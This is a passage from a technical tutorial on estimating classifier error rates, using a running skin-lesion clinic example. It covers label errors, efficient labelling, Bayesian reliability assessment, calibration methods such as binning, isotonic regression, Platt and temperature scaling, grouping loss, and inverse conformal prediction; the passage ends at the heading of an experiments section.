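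Reusing test cases can do little damage to the ranking of models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for a benchmark on which researchers had been comparing models for years. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse was not the main cause of the drop. Even so, a clinic that used the old images to estimate its error rate on the new ones would have been far off.

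### Wrong labels

Suppose 3% of the clinic's diagnoses are wrong. If these mistakes are randomly distributed across the photographs, most will be on photographs the classifier got right, and the clinic will count those correct predictions as errors. The measured error rate would then be about 15% instead of 12.4%, which is a conservative estimate. But a classifier trained on the same doctors' diagnoses may have learned their mistakes too. If it repeats every wrong diagnosis, the clinic will measure an error rate of only 9.4%.

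An expert needs to recheck the cases where the prediction and the label disagree, and also a random sample of the cases where they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements removes errors wrongly counted against the classifier, but misses cases where the classifier and the label are wrong in the same way, so the corrected error rate will tend to be too low.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then asked people to check them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, as were at least 6% of those in ImageNet's validation set. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, contained errors. A perfect classifier would have a measured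 error rate of 6% on a test set with 6% wrong labels, so differences of a point or two between good models there may mean very little.

Sometimes the true class is hard to establish. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a safety monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. A safe outcome after the monitor brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually with a simulation, and the label is then only as accurate as the simulation.

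### Getting more from each label

Labels are usually much harder to obtain than predictions. The clinic in the invented example can compute the classifier's confidence for all 10,000 photographs it takes in a year, but each diagnosis requires a biopsy or a specialist's time. Several methods use the predictions and confidences to reduce the number of labels needed.

In stratified sampling, the clinic draws separately from groups A, B and C and weights each group's error rate by the group's share of all photographs. This removes the chance variation in how many photographs come from each group. The clinic can make the estimate more precise still by labelling extra photographs in the groups whose results vary most. The best allocation makes the number of labels in each group proportional to the group's share of all photographs times √[p(1 − p)], where p is the group's error rate.

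With the error rates from the running example (4%, 16% and 40%), this means 612 labels from group A, 477 from B and 383 from C. These 1,472 labels give the same standard error as 2,000 random ones, so the clinic needs about a quarter fewer. The clinic won't know the three rates in advance and will have to guess them. Bad guesses make the weighted estimate less precise, but it is still right on average.

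Active testing goes further by choosing individual cases to label. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) use a second model to predict the classifier's loss on each unlabelled case, and pick cases with a high expected loss more often. Because the labelled sample then contains too many errors, they weight each case to correct for how likely it was to be picked. Dong and colleagues cite a similar method by Guerriero and colleagues, which chooses cases using other information about likely misclassifications and also gives unbiased estimates.

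A single error can dominate the estimate if it occurs on a case where the second model predicted almost no chance of error. If a photograph was a hundred times less likely to be picked than under random sampling, an error on it counts roughly a hundred times as much. A user can limit this effect by setting a minimum probability of picking each case.

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues in a 2023 paper of that name, uses the same random sample and adds predictions for the unlabelled cases. The clinic averages the error probabilities implied by the model's confidence over all its unlabelled photographs, which gives about 8.2%. On the labelled photographs, the actual error rate is 4.2 points higher than the implied rate. The clinic adds this difference to get an estimate of 12.4%. In this way, the labelled sample corrects for any systematic error in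 the model's confidence.

The number of labels this saves depends on how well the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. With 10,000 unlabelled photographs and the confidence values from the running example, the clinic would need about 1,750 labels to match the precision of plain counting with 2,000. Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than plain counting. A later version of the method avoids this in large samples by giving the predictions less weight when they are uninformative.

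The usual intervals for these methods rely on the normal approximation, so they are unsuitable when the sample contains only a few errors. A user who needs to support a claim that the error rate is very low needs another approach.

### Starting from what the assessor already believes

An assessor often has other reasons to trust a classifier, such as the record of similar systems or tests of its parts. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the results on the labelled cases. The assessor describes her beliefs about the error rate with a prior distribution, then gives more weight to the rates that make those results more likely. She can use the resulting posterior distribution to calculate the probability that the error rate is below a given limit.

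When testing finds few or no errors, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Even a uniform prior, which treats all error rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, implies a 99.9% probability, before any testing, that the error rate is above 1 in 1,000. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, object that a complete prior usually contains assumptions that nobody can justify.

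Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. She might state only that she is 90% confident the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method finds the one that least supports the claim she wants to make, for example that the error rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

We can work out this worst prior for a test without errors. Call the stricter target ε, the claimed limit b and the assessor's initial confidence θ. Among the error rates that meet the target, ε itself makes an error-free test least likely, so the worst prior puts all of θ there. Among the rates that violate the claim, those just above b make an error-free test most likely, so the remaining 1 − θ goes there. After n error-free cases, her confidence in the claim is therefore at least

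θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With θ = 90%, the assessor needs 830 error-free cases to be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 1 in 1,000. With θ = 50% she needs about 3,270, and with θ = 10% about 5,710. The classical bound required 3,000. The saving at 90% comes almost entirely from her prior belief, because she was already at least 90% sure of the claim and the test only had to raise this to 95%. Since she said nothing about rates below 1 in 10,000, no amount of testing can give her conservative support for a limit below that.

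Zhao and colleagues apply the method to deaths per mile driven. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles are as safe as human drivers, the classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that they are a hundred times safer needs 69 million miles, but one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. (The two kinds of confidence don't mean the same thing. The classical kind limits how often the method would be wrong, while the Bayesian kind is a probability for this particular system.)

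Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine how a single error changes this confidence. Their safety monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor errs less than about once in 9 billion decisions. After a long run without errors, she reaches 95% confidence in a weaker limit on its error rate, and the monitor then makes an error.

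The assessor's confidence can recover after a finite number of further correct decisions if her records don't show which kind of error occurred, but it may never recover if they do. Suppose the error was a false alarm and she had set a minimum only for the total error rate. Her stated beliefs are then consistent with a good monitor never raising a false alarm. Under the worst prior, the false alarm proves that the monitor is not good, and her confidence falls to zero permanently.

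If she can justify a minimum probability for each kind of error, even one as small as 10⁻¹⁵, her confidence can recover. But after an initial run of about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, this takes about 10¹³ more, roughly a thousand times as many as when she ignores the kind of error. Ignoring such detail can therefore make a cautious method overoptimistic. The study covers only two kinds of error, but a classifier with three classes has six, since each class can be mistaken for either of the others. A clinic should therefore record which class the classifier predicted each time it was wrong.

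Salako and Muhammad also let the assessor doubt that the decisions are independent. As error-free cases accumulate, her worst-case confidence first rises but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without errors starts to look like a stretch of easy conditions, which is weak evidence of what happens when conditions change.

What counts as conservative also depends on the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers the claim that software has about a 99% probability of handling its next 46 tasks without failure. With a uniform prior, supporting this claim requires 4,602 tasks without failure. If the assessor commits only to the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, it requires between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the ranges.

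Citing earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, they also explain that when a test reveals a failure and the fault is fixed, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start a new test from zero.

### Very rare failures

Some systems need error rates far below anything in the table. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) takes civil aircraft as its main example, where the requirement for critical systems was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

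For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has probability t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. For t = t₀ this is one half, so the system has even odds of lasting as long again as it has already lasted. To have even odds of surviving a billion hours, it must first run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Running many copies in parallel would shorten the test, but a classifier's test cases also need labels. Supporting an error rate of one in a billion takes 3 billion error-free cases, and a person labelling one per second without a break would need 95 years.

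A strong prior belief would close the gap, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that the usual evidence cannot justify one. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, an observer who started with no opinion should still give the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Running several independently written programs and comparing their answers helps less than hoped, because an input that is hard for one program is often hard for the others. Combining such evidence with testing increases confidence, but by much less than the several orders of magnitude still needed.

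Fixing the fault behind each failure found in testing also brings diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, and the remaining ones cause failures so rarely that fixing each one improves reliability only slightly.

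According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that it is very hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the common reading that the 1993 paper set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They say that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it, and that cheaper computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. They add that the longer the test, the more its result depends on whether the procedure for judging each answer can be trusted. For a classifier, that procedure is the labelling. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a flawless classifier will show about 30 apparent errors in 30,000 cases, and the clinic cannot support a claimed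 error rate of 1 in 10,000 until someone has checked them.

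## Turning the reported confidence into an error probability

The clinic can use its 2,000 diagnoses to measure the classifier's overall error rate and how far off its confidence is at each level. It can then use the same diagnoses to correct the classifier's confidence on new photographs. This correction, called post-hoc calibration, leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a separate function to convert its reported confidence c into a corrected value r(c). The estimated error probability is 1 − r(c).

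To find this function, we give each labelled photograph a score u, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reduces any number of classes to two outcomes. The four best-known methods differ mainly in the functions they allow.

### Histogram binning

Histogram binning divides the range of confidence into bins and replaces each confidence with the share of correct predictions in its bin:

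r(c) = (correct predictions in the bin that contains c) / (all predictions in that bin).

In the running example, the three groups can serve as bins. The classifier was right on 420 of the 500 photographs in group B, so r(0.90) = 0.84, and the 10% error probability implied by the confidence becomes 16%. Likewise, 2% becomes 4% in group A and 30% becomes 40% in group C. The average over all 2,000 photographs is now 12.4%, the same as the error rate originally counted, but a new photograph gets the error rate of its own group.

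Each corrected value needs enough labels in its own bin. The standard error is 1.6 percentage points in group B and 2.8 points in the smaller group C. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, prove a bound that holds for any data and applies to two multi-class versions of the method. If every bin contains at least k labelled cases, the expected calibration error after binning is at most √(1/(2k)). The bound is 10 points with 50 cases per bin and 1 point with 5,000. The actual error is usually smaller because the bound covers the worst case.

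Binning typically fails when a bin is too wide. If group B covers confidences from 0.85 to 0.95, a photograph at 0.86 gets the same 16% error probability as one at 0.94, even if the classifier is right more often at 0.94. Bins of equal width make this worse when most predictions are confident. For a 50-layer network that Gupta and Ramdas tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, nearly 92% of the test images fell into the bin from 0.9 to 1. Bins with equal numbers of cases would split this range.

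### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression lets the data determine the bins. It requires only that r never decreases as the confidence rises, and among all such functions it picks the one that minimises

Σ (u_i − r(c_i))²,

summed over the labelled cases. The algorithm sorts the cases by confidence and merges neighbours whenever the more confident ones are right less often. Suppose a classifier is right on 55% of photographs at confidence 0.6, 70% at 0.7, 66% at 0.8 and 85% at 0.9, with equally many photographs at each level. The share falls between 0.7 and 0.8, so the algorithm merges these two levels and gives both 68%.

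Because isotonic regression can put a step anywhere, it needs more labels than a method that estimates only one or two numbers. It is least reliable at the ends of the range. If the classifier is right on the 40 photographs with the highest confidence, isotonic regression gives all of them an error probability of 0%, although 40 cases without an error can't support an upper bound below 7.2%.

Venn–Abers prediction is a variant that reduces this problem. For each new photograph, it fits the isotonic function twice, once as if the prediction were right, which gives p₁, and once as if it were wrong, which gives p₀. It then estimates the probability that the prediction is right as p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). For a new photograph with a higher confidence than all 40, p₁ is 1 and p₀ is about 40/41, so the estimated error probability is 2.4% instead of zero.

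### Platt scaling

Platt scaling uses the log-odds of the confidence, ln[c/(1 − c)], which is 0 at a confidence of 0.5 and grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1. The corrected value is

r(c) = σ(a · ln[c/(1 − c)] + b), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The numbers a and b minimise the log loss on the labelled cases. The log loss is the average, over those cases, of −ln r(c) when the prediction is correct and −ln(1 − r(c)) when it is wrong. A value of a below 1 moves every confidence towards 0.5, and a negative b lowers all of them. For the running example, a is about 0.91 and b about −0.36.

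Because the method fits only two numbers, a and b, a few hundred labels can be enough. It fails when no choice of a and b gives the right correction, for example when the classifier's confidence is accurate at 0.6 and 0.99 but much too high in between.

Another version of Platt scaling puts c itself into the formula in place of its log-odds. The log-odds version leaves the confidence unchanged when a = 1 and b = 0. No values of a and b do this in the version that uses c, so it distorts a confidence that was already calibrated. In *CalArena*, a large comparison of calibration methods, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) found that this version made the probabilities of classical models worse on two-class tasks. Anyone reading a study's results for Platt scaling should check which version it used.

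### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling as a simplification of Platt scaling. It divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / [exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)].

The user chooses the T that minimises the log loss on the labelled cases. An overconfident classifier needs a T above 1, and an underconfident one needs a T below 1. Dividing the logits 4, 2 and 1 by a T of 2, for example, lowers the top-class probability from 0.84 to 0.63. The predicted class stays the same. A user who has only the class probabilities can use their logarithms as logits. In tests by Berta and colleagues on image classifiers, this was never significantly worse than using the original logits.

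The method needs the fewest labels of the four, but because it adjusts only one number, it cannot correct a model that is overconfident about moles and underconfident about melanomas, or overconfident only in part of the range. The running example has a mild form of this problem. The full method would need all the class probabilities for each photograph, so we use the two-outcome version, which is Platt scaling with b = 0 and a = 1/T. The best T is about 1.28.

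| Group | Implied by the confidence | Binning or isotonic | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| B | 10% | 16% | 16.2% | 15.2% |
| C | 30% | 40% | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| All | 8.2% | 12.4% | 12.4% | 11.6% |

Platt scaling fits almost perfectly here, but temperature scaling still underestimates the error rate in group C by 6 points. For 500 photographs like those in group C, a clinic using temperature scaling would expect 170 errors and get 200.

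### Calibration error and the overall rate

To measure how well a correction worked, the clinic needs labels that it did not use to fit the correction. Binning would otherwise look perfect, because on its own labels it matches the count in every bin. The clinic can then compute the expected calibration error, already used above for image classifiers:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |e_b − (1 − c_b)|,

summed over the bins, where bin b contains n_b of the n cases, e_b is the share of wrong predictions in it and c_b is its mean confidence. For the clinic's uncorrected confidence, the 4.2 percentage points come from 0.60 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.15 × 10.

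The gap between the implied and the actual overall error rate is also 4.2 points (12.4% − 8.2%). It can never be larger than the calibration error. If C is the confidence, then

|P(Y ≠ Ŷ) − E[1 − C]| = |E[P(Y ≠ Ŷ | C) − (1 − C)]| ≤ E|P(Y ≠ Ŷ | C) − (1 − C)|.

The left side is the gap in the overall rate and the right side is the calibration error. The inequality holds because positive and negative differences can cancel before we take the absolute value but not after. The two sides are equal for the clinic because its classifier is overconfident in all three groups.

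A second classifier could have the same confidences but error rates of 6% in group A, 10% in group B and 14% in group C. It would make 72 + 50 + 42 = 164 errors, exactly as many as its confidence implies, so the gap in the overall rate would be zero. Its calibration error would still be 4.8 points, because it is overconfident in group A and underconfident in group C. An insurer who pays the same amount for every error could safely use its average confidence, but its confidences would mislead a dermatologist deciding what to recheck. Ghandwani and colleagues point out this difference between the two measures, so they compared the calibration methods afresh on the overall rate instead of relying on earlier studies of calibration error.

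The calibration error also depends on how we choose the bins. If we put all of the second classifier's photographs into one bin, the calibration error falls from 4.8 points to zero, so wide bins can hide errors. Gupta and Ramdas note that binned estimates tend to be too low for methods with continuous outputs.

Small bins have the opposite problem, because they can show a calibration error when the true error is zero. If a bin contains ten predictions with confidence 0.90 from a perfectly calibrated classifier, one will be wrong on average, but 35% of such bins will have no errors and others will have two or more. The average absolute difference between accuracy and confidence is 7 points. With 1,000 predictions in the bin, it would be about 0.8 points. People commonly use around 15 bins, according to *Calibration of Multi-Class Probabilistic Classifiers* (Valk, 2022). A comparison between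 two models is fair only if both use the same number of bins and the same number of cases.

### Brier score and log loss

An estimate can have a low calibration error and still be useless. For instance, a constant estimate of 12.4% has zero calibration error because it matches the overall error rate. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) ranked 21 models on a measure of this kind, and a model that always outputs the overall class frequencies had the best average rank.

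The Brier score and the log loss avoid this problem. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that the true probabilities give the lowest expected score. When each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, the Brier score is the average of (r(c) − u)². The multi-class Brier score adds up the squared differences for all classes, and the multi-class log loss is the cross-entropy used in training. The table compares three sets of error probabilities for the clinic, taking its error rates as exact.

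| Error probabilities used | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10% and 30% (uncorrected) | 4.2 points | 0.095 | 0.324 |
| 4%, 16% and 40% (binned) | 0 | 0.093 | 0.312 |
| 12.4% for every photograph | 0 | 0.109 | 0.375 |

Both scores are worst for the constant 12.4%, because it no longer separates risky photographs from safe ones. Even the uncorrected confidence does better.

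The two scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme mistakes. If a method assigns an error probability of 0% to a wrong prediction, the log loss is infinite, whereas the Brier score adds at most 1 for that case. A clinic that wants to penalize false certainty may prefer the log loss. Berta and colleagues chose the Brier score as their main measure to avoid infinite values.

Neither score shows how much of the loss comes from poor calibration. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a Brier score of 0.15, which could be the best possible on a noisy problem or poor on an easy one. But when we apply a correction to a fixed classifier, any improvement in the score must come from better calibration, because the correction uses only the classifier's output and cannot add information about the photograph. For the clinic, the Brier score improves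 by 0.0026, which is exactly the average squared gap between the implied and actual error rates.

### One class or all classes

So far we have corrected the confidence without considering which class the classifier predicted. This can hide large errors in the confidence, as Gupta and Ramdas show with two kinds of patient. The classifier predicts disease 1 for the first kind and disease 2 for the second, always with confidence 0.6. It is correct for 20% of the first kind and all of the second. If both kinds are equally common, it is correct 60% of the time, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall, even though it is too high for the first kind and too low for the second.

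A patient knows which disease the classifier predicted, so Gupta and Ramdas argue that the probability should be conditional on the predicted class as well as the confidence. They call a classifier top-label calibrated if, among all cases where it predicts a given class with confidence p, a fraction p of the predictions are correct. In the example, the ordinary calibration error is zero, but the top-label calibration error is 40 percentage points.

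Their 50-layer network shows the same problem in a milder form. For CIFAR-10 images with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, its average confidence of 0.545 nearly matched its accuracy. But among these images, it was right only about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another. Across the four networks they tested, the top-label calibration error was often two to three times the ordinary calibration error.

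The obvious solution, calibrating separately for each predicted class, leaves fewer labels for each calibration. On CIFAR-100, Gupta and Ramdas had 5,000 labelled images for 100 classes, or about 50 per predicted class and, with 15 bins per class, about three per bin. Calibrating separately raised the top-label calibration error of the 50-layer network from 11.8 to 14.3 points. On CIFAR-10, with ten times as many images per class, it reduced the error from 2.5 to 2.0 points.

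Some users also need the probabilities of the classes the classifier did not predict. If it predicts a harmless mole with confidence 0.80, it matters a great deal whether the remaining 0.20 is for melanoma or for wart. The strictest requirement is that the whole list of class probabilities is right. For example, among all photographs given probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, 60% must belong to the first class, 30% to the second and 10% to the third. This is very hard to check because, even if we round to steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible lists for three classes and 8,008 for seven.

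A common compromise is to calibrate each class separately against all the others, so that 30% of photographs with a melanoma probability of 0.3 are melanomas. The corrected probabilities no longer add to 1, so most users divide them by their sum. Gupta and Ramdas found that this step can undo the benefit. For the 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, binning reduced the average calibration error per class from 0.46 to 0.28 points, but dividing by the sum raised it to 0.50. However, the version with this step had the lowest top-label calibration error on both datasets, so the best choice depends on which probability the user needs.

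Correcting each class's probability separately can also change which class has the highest probability. If the clinic then reports the new class, it has a new classifier and must count its errors again. A clinic that only wants the error probability of the existing predictions should keep those predictions and correct the confidence attached to them.

### Which method to choose

In a 2026 comparison, Manokhin and Grønhaug applied five calibration methods to 21 models on two-class problems with tabular data, such as medical or financial records. On average, Venn–Abers prediction reduced the log loss by 14.2%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Beta calibration resembles Platt scaling but has a third parameter. Isotonic regression reduced the Brier score by 3.7% but slightly increased the log loss. Error probabilities of exactly zero would produce this pattern.

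Results varied a lot around these averages. Platt scaling improved the log loss in only 49.8% of cases, and even beta calibration, which helped most often, failed to improve it in about a third. The strongest models rarely benefited. Part of the reason may be that the researchers took the calibration cases out of the training data, leaving less data to train the calibrated models. A clinic with few labels faces the same trade-off between training and calibration data.

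Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments, each with one model on one dataset, and ranked calibration methods by how much they improved the Brier score. On tabular data with two classes and classical models, no method was consistently better than leaving the probabilities alone. Calibration helped much more with image classifiers. With multi-class image classifiers, the uncorrected model beat fewer than 20% of the methods on average, while the best method beat nearly 95% of its competitors.

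That method, structured matrix scaling, multiplies the logits by a full matrix, so the corrected probability of melanoma can also depend on the logits for mole and wart. For seven classes this takes 56 parameters, and the method adds penalties that keep them small when labels are scarce. Ordinary matrix scaling, which has the same parameters but no penalties, was barely better than temperature scaling, which has only one parameter. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, matrix scaling would need about a million parameters, and an extension of temperature scaling performed best.

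Binning did poorly in this benchmark and often made the Brier score worse, although Gupta and Ramdas had found it better than temperature scaling on CIFAR-10. The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement. Gupta and Ramdas used calibration errors, and Berta and colleagues report that binning also scores well on such measures in their own data. The Brier score also counts the information lost when binning gives different confidences the same value. This loss hardly matters for estimating an overall error rate, but it does matter for choosing which photographs to recheck.

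The benchmark ranks methods on the whole list of class probabilities, and Berta and colleagues warn that the rankings could differ for the top class alone. Platt scaling on the log-odds is a reasonable first choice for a clinic that has a few thousand labels and only wants to know how likely its predictions are to be wrong. The clinic should then compare the result with the uncorrected confidence on fresh labels, since none of these methods reliably improves every model.

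### Why a calibrated confidence can be wrong for one input

After calibration, the 500 photographs in group B all have an error probability of 16%. Suppose the clinic took 250 of them with a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light, and 250 with an ordinary phone, and the classifier got 5 of the dermatoscope images and 75 of the phone images wrong. The error rates are then 2% and 30%, so 16% is wrong for both kinds of image.

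The calibration error is zero here, and none of the four methods can fix the problem, because they use only the confidence, which is the same for both kinds. Perez-Lebel and colleagues study this problem, which earlier work named grouping loss. They divide the expected score of a classifier into three parts. The calibration loss comes from the gap between the confidence and the average accuracy at that confidence. The grouping loss comes from differences in the true probability among inputs with the same confidence. The irreducible loss would remain even if we knew the true probability of every input.

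For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities at a given confidence. In group B, assuming that all images of one kind have the same error probability, the three parts are:

- calibration loss: (0.16 − 0.10)² = 0.0036
- grouping loss: the average of (0.02 − 0.16)² and (0.30 − 0.16)², which is 0.0196
- irreducible loss: the average of 0.02 × 0.98 and 0.30 × 0.70, which is 0.1148

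The parts add up to 0.138, the Brier score of the uncorrected confidence in group B. Calibration removes only the first part, which is less than a fifth the size of the grouping loss.

We could calculate the grouping loss only because we assumed that the error probability was the same within each kind of image. If it varies among the phone images, some of what we called irreducible loss is grouping loss, so splitting a group gives a lower bound on the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues look for splits automatically. They put inputs with similar confidence in a bin, then use half of the labelled cases to find regions of the network's internal representation where the classifier does better or worse. They measure the accuracy in each region on the other half, and subtract the differences that would arise by chance in small regions or because the confidences in a bin are not exactly equal.

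Most of the 15 image models tested, all trained on ImageNet, had a substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. After isotonic regression, the confidence of one ConvNeXt model was calibrated on average but still far too high for some images and too low for others. The models showed little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A language model that sorted questions by topic likewise showed no sign of grouping loss on topics from its training, but a clear grouping loss on new topics.

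This is encouraging for a clinic whose new photographs closely resemble the training data, though a lower bound near zero cannot rule out differences that the method missed. The clinic should be more careful if it has a new camera or a new group of patients.

### Calibrating within many groups

If the clinic knows that the type of camera matters, it can calibrate separately for each type. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends this idea by requiring the confidence to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, where the groups may overlap. A typical algorithm makes the same kind of correction as Roth and colleagues' procedure, but it looks for groups and confidence levels where the predicted error rate clearly differs from the actual one.

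For the clinic, the groups might include phone images, lesions on the face and patients over sixty. Multicalibration would separate the 2% and 30% error rates in group B if the type of camera is on the list. A patient's estimate is then right on average for each listed group she belongs to, which is a much stronger guarantee than ordinary calibration gives.

It is still a partial remedy because someone has to specify the groups, or at least the kind of rule that defines them, and each group needs labels. Calibration for phone images and for faces does not guarantee calibration for phone images of faces unless that combination is also a group. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics give more than a million full combinations, so a clinic with 2,000 labeled cases has none for nearly all of them.

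### The limit for a single input

A more modest goal is to give each photograph an interval, such as 10% to 20%, instead of an exact error probability. The intervals would contain the per-input error probability for 95% of photographs and, one might hope, become narrow with enough labels.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that, without assumptions about the data, this is impossible if no exact input has a positive probability of occurring. Her theorems apply to any outcome with two values, including whether a prediction is right or wrong. They hold even when the intervals only have to be correct for 95% of inputs on average, not for each one.

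The same difficulty arises with the rain forecasts that Roth and colleagues discuss. The clinic cannot use its labels to distinguish between two possible sources of photographs. In the first, every photograph has an error probability of 16%. In the second, the classifier is certain to be wrong on a random 16% of photographs and right on the rest, so each photograph's error probability is 0 or 1. A method that works for all data must work for the second source, so its intervals must contain the actual outcome, 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, at least 95% of the time. Because the two sources produce indistinguishable data, the intervals must also contain the outcome at least 95% of the time for the first source, even though the correct value there is always 16%.

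Barber also calculates how wide the intervals must be. Suppose the error probability is the same number t, at most one half, for all inputs, and the intervals may be wrong for a share α of inputs. Their average width is then at least 1 − α/(2t) when t is above α, and at least t/(2α) when t is below α. With α = 5%, the minimum is 84 percentage points for an error probability of 16%, 40 points for 4%, and 5 points for 0.5%. More labels would not reduce these minimums. Assumption-free intervals can therefore be short only where errors are very rare or nearly certain.

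The clinic can avoid this limit by assuming something about the photographs, for example that similar ones have similar error probabilities. It can then estimate the error probability for one photograph from the errors on its nearest neighbours. But the intervals will be wrong if the assumption is wrong, and the method needs a lot of data when each input has many features. Under a standard smoothness assumption that Barber discusses, halving the estimation error takes about 16 times as many labels with two features and 4,096 times as many with ten.

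The theorem does not apply when exact inputs recur. For example, an insurer whose classifier uses only ten yes-or-no answers from a claim form has at most 1,024 different inputs. The insurer can count the errors for each common input separately, and the intervals around the error rates will narrow as claims come in.

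## Estimating the error rate with conformal prediction

The calibration methods above correct a classifier's confidence but don't guarantee that the corrected value is right. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee for any classifier and any source of data. It produces a set of classes, such as {melanoma, mole}, that contains the true class with at least the probability the user chose in advance. Ghandwani and colleagues reverse this procedure by starting from the classifier's single answer and working out how often such a one-class set would miss the true class.

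### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction needs a trained classifier and a hold-out set, usually called the calibration set. The user also chooses a score s(x, y) that measures how badly class y fits input x. Ghandwani and colleagues use the cumulative probability, which they compute by ranking the classes from most to least probable and adding up the probabilities down to and including class y. For a lesion with probabilities 0.70 for melanoma, 0.20 for mole and 0.10 for wart, the scores are 0.70, 0.90 and 1.00.

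To build sets that miss the true class at most a share α of the time, the user takes three steps:

1. Compute the score of the true class for each of the n calibration cases.
2. Sort these scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new input, return every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

With the clinic's 2,000 photographs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 1,901st smallest score. If that score is 0.97, the set for the lesion above contains melanoma and mole but not wart.

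The guarantee assumes that the new photograph comes from the same source as the calibration cases. The score of its true class is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 2,001 (ignoring ties). The set contains the true class if that score is among the lowest 1,901, which has probability 1,901/2,001, or just over 95%. This holds however good the classifier is, but a poor classifier produces larger sets.

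Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that the probability in this guarantee averages over everything random, including the calibration cases and the new input. It doesn't guarantee that 95% of the sets for one kind of lesion will contain the true class. They also prove that a guarantee for each input would be nearly useless. If a method guarantees coverage of 1 − α at every input, whatever the source of the data, then at any input with zero probability of recurring exactly, its sets must contain on average at least a fraction 1 − α of all classes. For seven classes and 90% coverage, that is at least 6.3 classes. The user could do as well by ignoring the photograph and returning all seven classes 90% of the time and none otherwise.

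### Reversing the procedure

The predicted class Ŷ can be treated as a one-member set, {Ŷ}, and the classifier is wrong exactly when this set doesn't contain the true class. The probability of this is the set's miss rate. Inverse conformal prediction (InvCP) estimates the miss rate of {Ŷ}, reversing ordinary conformal prediction, which produces a set for a given miss rate.

Ghandwani and colleagues first sort the calibration scores s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ. The predicted class of a new input x comes first in the ranking, so its score is the top-class probability. They find the first calibration score that is at least this high and call its position γ(x). The miss rate for x is then

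α(x) = 1 − γ(x)/(n + 1).

At this level, the conformal set is just large enough to contain the predicted class. If 1,500 of the clinic's 2,000 calibration scores are below a new photograph's top-class probability, γ(x) is 1,501 and α(x) is 25%. Averaging α(x) over many unlabeled inputs estimates the overall error rate. The user doesn't have to fit a function or choose bins.

### The experiments

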